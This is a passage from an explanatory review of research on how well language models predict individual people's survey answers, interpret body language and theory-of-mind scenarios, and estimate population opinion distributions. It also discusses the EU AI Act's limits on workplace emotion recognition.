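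The model's survey answers matched the person's 68.85% of the time. That figure is hard to judge on its own because participants repeated their own answers only 81.25% of the time after two weeks. Dividing the model's accuracy by this consistency, called the *retest ceiling*, gives a *normalised accuracy* of 0.85, the 85% that Simile's founders reported.

The ratio also makes weak predictions look strong. Simulations that used only demographic facts had a normalised accuracy of 0.71. In a later revision of the paper, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and added a simpler baseline, which predicts that everyone will give the most common answer to each question.

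| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks apart | 79.5% |

A forecaster who knows nothing about a participant can therefore reach a normalised accuracy of about 0.75. The demographic profile adds roughly one percentage point to the raw score. The interview improves predictions about individuals much more. It adds ten points, which is half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency. The interview and survey answers together close two-thirds of that gap.

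Some of the model's accuracy comes from finding answers in the interviews. The interviews contain the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, and give a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions studying full-time, the model can guess that they don't have a supervisor at work. The facts seem to matter more than the participants' way of speaking, because bullet-point summaries of the interviews did nearly as well as the full transcripts (68.7%). Deleting a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy by only about two points.

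The interviews didn't help predict people's choices in economic games, such as how much money to give away. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated choices differed from the real ones by 0.28 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice was equally accurate, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to simulated players acting too much like people maximising their earnings. They suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express without showing how far they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake.

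### The same twins on old and new questions

The individual interviews are private, so outsiders cannot easily check these results. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset that anyone can use. For it, 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences, and took part in well-known experiments on biases in judgement. Two to four weeks later, they repeated the experiments and a study of which products they would buy at given prices. The researchers built a digital twin of each person from some of the answers and had it predict the answers they had left out.

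The accuracy measure in this study gives partial credit for near misses. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 6, the error is one-sixth of the range, so the twin scores 0.83. Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.717, and the participants' own retest score was 0.817. Toubia and colleagues report the ratio of these scores, 87.7%. But random guessing scored 0.592, so the twins closed only about 56% of the gap between guessing and the retest score.

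These experiments were famous and probably appeared in the model's training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) therefore invited the same people back for 19 new studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers then compared four sets of predictions, three of them from GPT-4.1.

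| What the predictions used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model, with no facts about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model and the person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 0.197 is weak, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Compared with the 14 demographic facts alone, a record of over 500 answers improved the correlation somewhat but made no detectable difference to accuracy. The twins' answers were closer to what the model answered when given no facts about anyone than to the answers of the people they represented.

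Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the earlier answers. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. The newer models did no better, though these results don't cover models released since.

### Being accurate without knowing anyone

The twins scored slightly higher on the new questions (0.748) than on the old ones (0.717). But Toubia and colleagues found their results encouraging, while Peng and colleagues found theirs disappointing. Both reactions are reasonable because accuracy and correlation measure different things.

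Suppose 80 out of 100 people answer yes to a question. A model that predicts yes for everyone is 80% accurate, although it can't tell any two people apart. If people repeat their own answers 90% of the time, the model's normalised accuracy is 80/90, or 89%, which would look impressive on its own.

A second model predicts that 20 particular people will say no, and is right about ten of them. It correctly predicts that 70 others will say yes, so its accuracy is also 80%. But its predictions correlate with the answers at 0.375, and someone who wanted to talk to the people who say no would find half of them with this model and none with the first.

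Correlations can also mislead. Peng and colleagues compute them across people for each question, while Park and colleagues compute them across questions for each person. The second correlation is higher when a model correctly predicts which questions most people answer with a high number, so it partly measures knowledge about people in general.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, set out to remove the credit that a model gets for knowing the average. (Lee is the critic of simulated people whose talk came up earlier.) Let $z_{pi}$ be person $p$'s answer to question $i$, $\hat z_{pi}$ the model's prediction and $\bar z_i$ the average human answer to that question. They compute

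$$R^2 = \mathrm{Corr}^2\!\left(z_{pi}-\bar z_i,\; \hat z_{pi}-\bar z_i\right),$$

the share of people's departures from the average that the predictions explain. A model that always predicts the average explains nothing.

The first version of their paper reported that predictions explained 3.05% of these departures, against a retest benchmark of 53.6%. The four datasets cover more than 400,000 participants, but the 3.05% comes from 1,728 people in the studies by Peng and colleagues, and the benchmark comes from Twin-2K-500. A later revision gives 4.44% for the studies by Peng and colleagues and 5.28% for Twin-2K-500, with a retest benchmark of 61.2%. Across all four datasets, the result ranges from 1.83% to 10.77%, and the highest figure is based on only four questions about political attitudes.

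The ceiling is demanding because it is what a perfect predictor of everything stable in people's answers would explain. The participants' earlier answers are a fairer comparison for the model, because a single earlier answer contains noise of its own. Scored with the same formula, those answers would explain about 37% of the departures (0.612²), far more than the model's 5%.

Ahn and colleagues also compared each model with a predictor that uses no information about the person and gives the average answer of the other participants. This predictor was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. On the studies by Peng and colleagues, it scored 76.9 out of 100 and the twins scored 75.8. The twins' accuracy is therefore no evidence that they capture the individuals they are modelled on. They may still be useful to a firm with a question that nobody has answered yet, because there is no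 average answer to use instead.

The twins' predictions contain real information about individuals, but very little. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure that had been 3.05% never exceeded 0.03%.

### Why a long profile helps so little

Ahn and colleagues explain this by splitting the differences between people's answers and the average in Twin-2K-500 into three parts. Only 6.4% of the variation comes from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. Another 38.8% is noise that changes from one occasion to the next. The remaining 54.8% is stable but specific to one person and one question. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovers 58% of this last part, while the twin recovers about 10%.

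In the meeting, a profile that describes the engineer as cautious is weak evidence about whether she thinks March is too early for this product. Her notes from the day before show whether she does. Asking her a hundred more questions about her personality would add little to the notes, and might not help much even if there were no notes.

Relevance may also explain most of the difference between the interview study and the twin studies. Park and colleagues asked about people's lives and attitudes, which often came up in the interviews. Peng and colleagues asked people to react to new material that had little to do with their earlier answers. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that the twins in Twin-2K-500 recovered much more on ten questions about policy than on the rest. But the interview study also used a newer model and counted only exact matches, so we can't tell from this comparison how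 much of the gain came from relevance.

Fine-tuning has had mixed results. Ahn and colleagues examined Socrates, a Qwen model trained on people's responses in 170 studies. One version explained 7.57% of the departures from the average in those studies, but only 0.73% in 40 studies outside its training data. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.77% in the same 40 studies. Socrates had apparently learned about particular studies rather than about people. In the interview study, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B predicted survey answers better than any prompt did, but its training included participants' responses from the same study. For the economic games, it predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

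Richer data can make predictions fairer even when the average gain is small. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In the interview study, the gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 percentage points with demographic profiles to 2.7 with interviews and survey answers combined. The participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 points between the same groups.

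A twin can give consistent answers without resembling the person, so asking it every question twice doesn't test the resemblance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured how consistently GPT-5-mini answers when given the same persona and question again. Its retest reliability averaged 0.825 over 15 outcomes, higher than many survey questions would reach with people, but its answers had only about 62% of the variance of the human answers.

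### Inferring a person from what they write

An assistant usually has only a person's messages to go on, not a questionnaire or interview. Ahn and colleagues mention PersonaTwin, a system that updates its profile of a person from what they say in conversation, and whose developers report better predictions. But a single message may reveal little about lasting traits. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each from a different forum, and used a text-analysis program to score them for personality traits. At most about 2% of the real variation in the scores was between users, and the rest was between posts by the same user.

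People do have stable personality traits. When participants in the interview study filled in a personality questionnaire twice, their trait scores correlated at 0.95. The program probably treats the effects of a post's topic and audience as signs of personality. An assistant that stores "anxious" after one worried message could make the same mistake. The note "thinks March is too early" is safer because it records the engineer's opinion on a particular question, and the assistant can ask her whether she still holds it.

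*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) uses public writing on a much larger scale. Its method, called a mixture of minds, groups people with similar writing and fine-tunes a separate adapter for each group. An adapter is a comparatively small set of extra weights that modifies a shared model, in this case Google's Gemma 4 12B. A language model then extracts personal attributes from the texts, along with survey questions that the writer has in effect answered. Before predicting an answer, the system generates a short description of the emotions the question might evoke.

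Dahiya works for Semilattice, which built the system for a customer interested in small merchants who take card payments in person. The company dropped the adapters that trained badly and kept about 400. The median of these scored 0.775 on questions with ordered answers. Dahiya calls this state of the art because it exceeds the 0.717 from Toubia and colleagues and the 0.748 from Peng and colleagues.

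Those scores come from different people answering different questions, and Dahiya accepts that they are only indicative. A language model derived the merchants' test questions from their own writing, which it could have misread, and nobody measured how consistently merchants would answer them. The paper also doesn't include the most important comparison, which is with the average answer. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, the average answer alone scores 0.769, so 0.775 could reflect very little knowledge of individual merchants. Dahiya describes the outputs as tendencies of a population, not as predictions about private individuals. Specialised adapters may help, but this test can't show that they do.

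### From a belief to an action

A model can also be right about what someone believes but fail to use that belief to predict what they will do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mould in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and takes it to the till. The model has to answer whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

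Leading models answered the first question correctly more than 95% of the time. On the second, accuracy fell by at least 30 percentage points for most of the large models, including GPT-5, which the researchers added in an update. The best was o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step, with 84.1%.

Guessing between the two options would score 50%, but several smaller models scored below 40%. A model can only score that low by repeatedly making the same mistake, which is to predict what Mary would do if she knew what the reader knows. The equivalent in the meeting would be an assistant that correctly notes that the lead is unaware of the engineer's doubt, then predicts that the lead will ask the engineer about it.

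*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tests whether models lack the ability to make this step or have it but don't use it. Llama-3.1-8B identified the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the action 28.9% of the time. When the researchers reminded it of the mental state before asking about the action, it got 63.2% right. With both the reminder and a little extra training on an answered question from a related story, it got 69.7% right.

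Much of the failure therefore came from the model not using what it had already worked out. But 63.2% is not far above guessing, and help with one question can lower the score on another. Including an answered example in the prompt raised Llama's score on actions to 66.0% but lowered its score on whether the action was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The size of the gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, another set of stories, the three models that Saxena and colleagues tried scored at most 8.5 points lower on applying beliefs than on a simpler question about a character's attitude.

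All three were small models with published weights, the largest having about 20 billion parameters, so the gap may well be narrower in the best commercial assistants of late 2026. A developer who isn't sure can have the assistant list what each person knows before it predicts what anyone will do, and measure whether its predictions improve.

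## What can a model read from body language?

The engineer told the assistant in writing that March is too early, but in the meeting she only nods. Her nod is a *non-verbal cue*, a category that also includes gaze, gesture, posture, facial movement, distance and tone of voice. An assistant that works only with text never receives the nod. A *multimodal model*, a language model that also takes images, video or sound as input, may receive it but still has to interpret it.

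### From a nod to a conclusion

Suppose the lead says, "About the launch, I'd like us to go for March," and the engineer nods to show that she is listening. If the minutes record her as agreeing, the assistant has gone wrong at one or more of five steps:

1. Detect the cue. Her head dipped and came up again, whereas a look at her notes would have kept it down.
2. Attribute it to a person. The engineer nodded, and the designer next to her didn't.
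3. Align it with speech. She nodded at "About the launch", before the lead had named a month.
4. Infer a state. A nod in the middle of someone else's sentence often means "go on", while a nod in reply to "Do you agree?" usually means yes.
5. Judge how confident to be. A polite person nods whether or not she agrees.

Probability theory shows how much the nod should count. If $A$ means that the engineer agrees and $n$ that she nods, then

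$$\frac{P(A\mid n)}{P(\text{not }A\mid n)}=\frac{P(n\mid A)}{P(n\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

Suppose a person nods 80% of the time when she agrees and 60% of the time when she doesn't. If the assistant's initial estimate that she agrees is 50%, a nod should raise it to 57%. If her notes had already lowered the estimate to 10%, the nod should raise it only to 13%.

*UUBench* (2026), a test for animated characters that converse with people, deducts a point if a character briefly mistakes a head movement that means "I heard you" for tentative agreement. It awards three points if the character goes ahead with only the part of a proposal that the person confirmed and leaves the rest open.

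### How video reaches the model

In many systems, the language model receives still frames taken from the video at intervals and a speech recogniser's transcript of the soundtrack, rather than the continuous video. Some models, such as Gemini and Qwen's Omni series, can also take sound directly.

The interval between frames matters because a nod may last only half a second. At eight frames per second, it would appear in about four frames. If a system spreads 32 frames evenly over a half-hour meeting, they are 56 seconds apart and miss nearly every nod. A single frame of the engineer with her chin down could show her nodding or reading. The transcript records the words "all right" but not her weary tone, and it omits the two-second pause before her reply unless somebody marks the pauses.

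Liu, Rabbani and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Gaze of LLMs*, reviewed 176 papers on systems that use language models to interpret human behaviour. The systems took in video in 109 of the papers and sound in 89. The language model itself received text in 171 papers, with nothing else in 77 of them and only still images added in another 72. Liu and colleagues call this a "modality-to-text bottleneck", and argue that it strips out timing, tone and other subtle cues.

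The review also found that only about 22% of the papers dealt with facial expressions or gaze. Nearly 64% analysed people individually, even when several were present, and few examined turn-taking or how people coordinate. A system that analyses people individually may describe four people at a table and still have no information about who is waiting for whom. The review covers papers only up to August 2025, and more than half of them used GPT models, so it provides little evidence about the newest systems. But *Social Signal Bench* (2026) still gives sampled frames and a transcript to models that cannot take video with sound.

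### Missed cues and invented meanings

*Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tests several of the five steps separately. Its dataset, MOTION2MIND, covers 222 types of cue and 397 mental states, in four-second clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows. In one task, the model detects whether a given cue, such as touching the neck, appears in the clip. In another, it receives the cue with up to a minute of dialogue and chooses the most likely meaning from four options. For some cues, the right answer is that they have no particular meaning, as when somebody is simply sitting forward.

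| | Says correctly whether a cue appears | Interprets a meaningful cue | Recognises a meaningless cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 89.0% | 76.3% | 86.3% |
| Graduate students in other fields | 92.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 45.0% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 64.9% | 49.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 66.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 69.3% | 65.5% | 30.0% |

The two OpenAI models scored below chance at detection, and o1 missed even obvious cues such as a smile. The yes-or-no format is a crude measure, though. A small model, InternVL3-2B, scored 95.6%, probably by nearly always answering that the cue appeared. When models had to pick the right cue from several, they scored between 59% and 68%.

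Lee and colleagues report that even people without training in psychology beat every model at interpretation. The separate results for meaningful and meaningless cues show that the whole gap comes from the meaningless ones. On meaningful cues, the four models in the table did slightly better than the students. The models' typical error was to find meaning where there was none, and the same error leads a model to count a polite nod as a vote for March.

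When given no video, the models were better than the psychologists at matching cues to the meanings in the reference book behind the test. So a lack of information about what cues are supposed to mean doesn't explain the models' errors. o1 also chose the next line of dialogue correctly 95.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the psychologists, presumably by relying mainly on the script, since it detected cues so poorly.

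The reference book, a popular dictionary of body language by former FBI agent Joe Navarro, is a weak point because its account of a cue may not hold for everyone. The models, from 2024 and early 2025, are also old by now.

This kind of task is still hard for newer models. *Social Signal Bench* tests whether they can identify ten social signals in video, including confusion, scepticism and disagreement. It uses a version of the F1 score, which falls when a model misses a signal or reports one that isn't there. Muse Spark 1.3 scored highest, with 40.9 out of 100, and five of the six leading models scored at least 39.6. People disagree about such signals too, so a low score alone doesn't show that the models are bad at this. But four people who heard only the sound of some of the clips scored 40.6, about the same as the best models did with the video.

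*FriendBench* (2026) tests the simpler task of judging whether two people in a conversation already know each other. A crowd of human raters with video was right about 72% of the time, and the best models matched that overall accuracy. But the strongest models tended to answer "stranger" regardless of the pair, and they missed visible cues that people used in addition to speech.

*MIMEQA*, by Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, tests what models can understand without speech, using 806 questions about 101 videos of mime artists. People answered 86.0% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.3% correctly with the videos and 15.5% with only the questions, so it did learn something from the videos. Mime is a hard case because viewers have to imagine objects that aren't there, which they rarely have to do in a product meeting. Still, the result suggests that models of that generation relied heavily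 on words to make sense of what they saw.

### Who did it, and to whom

In a group, the assistant also has to connect each cue with the right person. *Omni-MMSI* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of people playing Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who is lying. The clips lasted about 14 seconds and showed five people on average. A model had to identify whom a speaker meant by "you", "he" or "she" from the raw sound and video.

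Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 37.7% of the time on one set of recordings and 44.8% on the other, compared with about 20% for picking one of five people at random. It matched speech to the right player only about half the time. The researchers had numbered the players from left to right, so if the model missed a player hidden behind another, it could misnumber everyone to her right.

Li and colleagues gave their own system a photo and a five-second voice sample of each player, which separate programs matched to the recording. This raised attribution accuracy to 79% and 77% on the two sets. But the system still correctly identified whom "you" or "she" referred to only 43.1% and 47.0% of the time. Gemini did about equally well with the same photos and voice samples. Knowing who is speaking is therefore only part of knowing whom they are speaking to. Attribution should be easier on a video call, where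 each participant usually has a separate picture and microphone.

Gestures raise the same difficulty. For *SocialGesture*, Cao, Virupaksha and colleagues collected 9,889 clips of people pointing at, showing, giving or reaching for things with others present. They tested seven models without extra training, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini.

| Question | Random choice | Best model |
|---|---|---|
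| Is anyone making one of these gestures? | 50.0% | 75.7% |
| Which of the four gestures is it? | 25.0% | 81.8% |
| Is it directed at a person? | 50.0% | 65.1% |
| Where in the picture is its target? | 18.9% | 29.4% |

The best models could name the gesture fairly well, but they were barely better than chance at finding its target. None counted the people in the scene correctly more than 70% of the time. Training on the dataset raised one Qwen model's accuracy at finding targets from 9.6% to 51.3%, but lowered its accuracy at detecting whether there was a gesture from 74.2% to 33.1%.

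These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may do better. The shortage of training data may be a longer-lasting obstacle. *GRASP* (2026) reports that large datasets connecting gaze and gestures with social reasoning are scarce, and provides one for videos of several people.

### Seeing a cue and using it

A model can recognise a sad face and still not respond to it. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this called AgentViSS, with 240 scenarios based on the first season of the sitcom *Friends*. In one, Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture suggest otherwise, and Monica should notice and support him. Models play all the characters. They see an image of the group and a portrait of each character. The program can redraw a portrait as that character's expression changes.

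Some tasks test whether a model stays in character. Others test whether it adjusts to the other characters' words and expressions, and whether it brings about a particular result. Three models act as judges, giving full credit for a task achieved and a quarter for one partly achieved. Seven models averaged 94.4 out of 100 for staying in character and 57.4 for tasks that involved managing the interaction.

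Most models had particular trouble adjusting to others. They averaged 31.2 on this task when given the images directly, and 49.6 when they first had to describe the visible expressions and postures in words. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 34.1 to 71.8. Human checkers gave Claude's descriptions 2.94 out of 3, so it could evidently see the expressions but didn't reliably use them unless prompted to describe them. Models had the same trouble using what they knew in the story about Mary and the mouldy Pringles.

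Turning video into text discards detail, but these models did better with a description than with the images themselves, and worst with neither. For the meeting, it may help to have the assistant write down "the engineer nodded while the lead was still speaking" before it drafts the minutes, because a plain transcript loses that timing.

Larger groups seemed harder. When models described the images first, their average score for adjusting to others was 53.7 in scenes with two characters and 30.9 in scenes with five, although only four scenes had five characters. The test also differs from real life, as its characters come from one American comedy and its images are stylised stills. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were also among the models tested. Wan and colleagues say the test is not meant for inferring the emotions of real people.

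### Can a face show what someone feels?

Tests like MOTION2MIND count an interpretation as correct if human annotators chose it. The annotators may all agree that an actress looks anxious when she isn't. A model that scored 100% would have learned to interpret body language as observers do, which is useful for predicting how the others at the table will react to the engineer's face. Whether it could also identify what she feels is much disputed.

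*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, reviews the evidence on six emotions, including anger and fear, and the facial movements that supposedly express them. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they are angry without scowling. They also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. If $n$ is a scowl and $A$ is anger in the formula for the nod, then $P(n\mid A)$ is low and $P(n\mid \text{not }A)$ is too high, so the face alone is weak evidence of the feeling.

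Both probabilities also change with culture and situation. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues found in 2016 that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea tended to see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western participants usually call fearful. Japanese listeners often nod just to show that they are following, so a model that learned from conversations in which nods usually mean yes would misread these nods.

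Other psychologists think this critique addresses too narrow a view of emotional expression. Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that six emotions and six standard faces leave out most of what people express. In their view, face, voice and body together convey many more states, often as blends. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues analysed six million videos from 144 countries by computer. They found that 16 facial expressions each tended to occur in particular contexts, and that these associations were about 70% the same across 12 world regions.

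Barrett objected that the program had learned its categories from human raters, so its labels reflected how those raters saw faces. The study also recorded contexts, not feelings. Even if the associations hold worldwide, they are averages over millions of videos, so using them to infer what the engineer feels at 10.15 on a Tuesday would repeat the error that Robinson found in the use of state percentages. The critics have the stronger case on inferring a private feeling from a single expression. Anyone who concludes that faces carry no information goes further than Barrett's review does, and the defenders have a good reply to that claim.

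Inferences about what people are doing are less open to the objection than inferences about what they feel. A camera can show that the engineer is looking at the accountant, or that she leaned forward and drew breath as the lead finished. If a model predicts from this that she is about to speak, everyone will know within a second or two whether it was right. In a 2009 comparison of ten languages, Tanya Stivers and colleagues found that speakers of all ten tended to answer questions quickly and avoid talking over one another. In most of the languages, they answered faster when the questioner was looking at them. The average gap before an answer varied between languages by only a fraction of a second.

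Inferring attention from gaze is a little less reliable, because a person can look at a speaker while thinking about something else, or listen while looking at the table. A cautious assistant would record where the engineer was looking and treat any conclusion about her interest in the topic as a guess.

### What EU law forbids

European Union law restricts this kind of inference in the example's setting. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, as well as selling them or putting them into service for that purpose. The only exception is for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

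The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as faces, voices and movements. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, list happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction among the emotions. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects tired drivers does not count. They also exclude the mere detection of a smile, a head movement or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The recitals give partly scientific reasons for concern about these systems, citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which closely match the criteria in Barrett's review.

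Under these definitions, Article 5(1)(f) would let the assistant record that the engineer nodded, but would forbid it to infer from her face that she is anxious. Disagreement is harder to classify, because it isn't on the recital's list of emotions but often accompanies an emotion that is. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 say that inferring emotions from written text falls outside the definition because text is not biometric data. The engineer's notes are therefore a safer source than her face, legally as well as scientifically. In an example close to this meeting, the guidelines treat a system that monitors a team's emotional tone from the voices and images in its video calls as prohibited, even if its purpose is to prevent conflict.

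## How well can a model predict a whole population?

A project lead choosing a launch date may want to know how customers would react to a launch in March. The lead only needs the distribution of reactions, such as 50% in favour, 30% indifferent and 20% against. A model can predict this distribution correctly while knowing very little about each customer.

### Replacing a survey sample

Silicon sampling goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 answer survey questions in the place of particular Americans and compared the results with real surveys. A firm that wanted to try this on its customers would go through five steps:

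1. Draw up profiles in which age, income, past purchases and so on occur as often as they do among the customers.
2. Turn each profile into a short backstory and put it in a prompt.
3. Add the survey question and record the model's answer, starting a new conversation for each profile.
4. Count the answers.
5. Check the method on questions that real customers have already answered.

Step 3 uses new conversations because a model's earlier answers can affect its later ones. If one conversation contains every simulated customer, the 200th answer depends on the 199 before it. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) describes tests by Falck and colleagues in which the predictions of GPT-4 and other models drifted as the models added their own output to the prompt.

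For step 5, Argyle and colleagues set a standard they called *algorithmic fidelity*. The simulated answers should reproduce both the overall percentages and how attitudes, background and behaviour go together in matching groups of people. A simulation could get the 50/30/20 split exactly right and still be useless for advertising if it attributed students' enthusiasm to pensioners.

### Why averages are easier than persons

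Suppose customers rate the March launch from 0 to 1, and the model's prediction for customer $i$ is wrong by $b + e_i$. The bias $b$ is the same for everyone, perhaps because the model is too optimistic about new products. The individual errors $e_i$ are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the firm averages the predictions for $N$ customers, the individual errors partly cancel out, and the mean squared error of the average is

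$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Let $b = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.4$. For one customer, the mean squared error is 0.0025 + 0.16 = 0.1625, so the typical error (its square root) is about 0.40, which makes the prediction nearly worthless. For 1,000 customers, the mean squared error is 0.0025 + 0.00016 = 0.00266, and the typical error is about 0.052, almost all of it from bias. Simulating a million customers would only reduce the typical error to 0.050, because the bias would remain.

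A large silicon sample can therefore look much more precise than it is. If the firm treated 1,000 simulated answers with a spread of 0.4 as an ordinary survey, it would report a margin of error of about ±0.025, even though the average is off by twice that. Madden describes a method by Huang and colleagues that limits how many simulated answers count towards the margin of error, based on how well the model matches human data.

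### The distance between two distributions

An average can also hide a wrong distribution. If half of the customers love the launch and half hate it, a model that makes everyone indifferent gets the average right. Researchers therefore often compare whole distributions using the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

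The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a firm's real customers are 50% in favour, 30% indifferent and 20% against, while the model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.2. This means the firm would have to change the answers of 20% of the simulated customers to make the two distributions match.

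Whether a distance of 0.2 is good depends on how hard the question is. On this question, a forecaster with no information could give each of the three answers a probability of one third and be 0.167 away from the real customers, which is closer than the model came.

### A test on 20 datasets

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built this comparison into their score. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the uniform one, then

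$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right).$$

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The model in the example scores −20. (The benchmark itself divides by the average of $\mathrm{TV}(P,U)$ over a dataset, because the formula breaks down when people's own answers are uniform.)

SimBench combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality questionnaires, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. The prompt describes a broad population, such as American crowdworkers, in one part of the test and a narrower group, such as people aged 30 to 49, in another. The models predict how the group's answers are distributed, rather than answering as one person at a time. Hu and colleagues asked the assistants to state the percentage of people who would choose each option, and read base models' predictions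 from the probabilities they assigned to the options.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34.52 |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 28.40 |
| OLMo-2-32B (the best base model) | 15.90 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | −21.36 |

Most of the 45 models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. The best model closed about 40% of the gap between a uniform guess and the human answers. Larger models did better, but more reasoning before answering did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored slightly lower (39.46) when it could reason at length.

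The scores also varied a lot between tasks. Models did best on ordinary questions about opinions and attitudes, and worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. On Machiavellianism, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess. So a silicon sample is probably more reliable on what customers think of the firm's product than on whether they will buy it.

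Describing a narrower group also lowered scores by 1.3 to 4.6 points for the five models examined. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for groups defined by gender (1.2 points). Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

These models are now several generations old. Among eight of them, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, so newer models may well do better. But eight models is a small sample, and the correlation with competition mathematics, where recent progress has been especially fast, was only 0.48.

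### Agreement and disagreement

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, improved some of these predictions and worsened others. To find out which, Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with the assistants made from them, sorting the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when answers are split evenly among all the options.

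Instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The customers' 50/30/20 split has an entropy of 0.94, so a base model would tend to do better on the firm's question.

Hu and colleagues estimate that assistants gain about 6.5 points on average because they are better at following the instruction to predict a distribution, and lose about 1.7 because their predictions are too concentrated on a few answers. Overall, the larger assistants beat their base models. In the Psych-201 tests, however, base models did better in nearly every comparison. The two results are compatible because the Psych-201 models had to predict what single participants did, whereas assistants in SimBench could give the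 spread of answers in percentages. The same assistant may be poor at simulating 1,000 customers one at a time but better at estimating how they would divide.

### Better on individuals, worse on the population

A model can predict individuals better than another model does but predict the population worse. Suppose 60 of 100 customers would say yes and 40 would say no. One model predicts yes for everyone. It is right about 60 people but overstates the share of yes answers by 40 percentage points. Another model predicts yes for 60 customers chosen at random and no for the other 40. It is right about only 52 people on average (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52), but it predicts the 60/40 split exactly.

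*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in four datasets. Three came from surveys about party preference, immigration and religion. The fourth contained Chinese social media users' reactions to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's shares. Without profiles, the distributions from 11 models differed from the human ones by 0.13 to 0.83.

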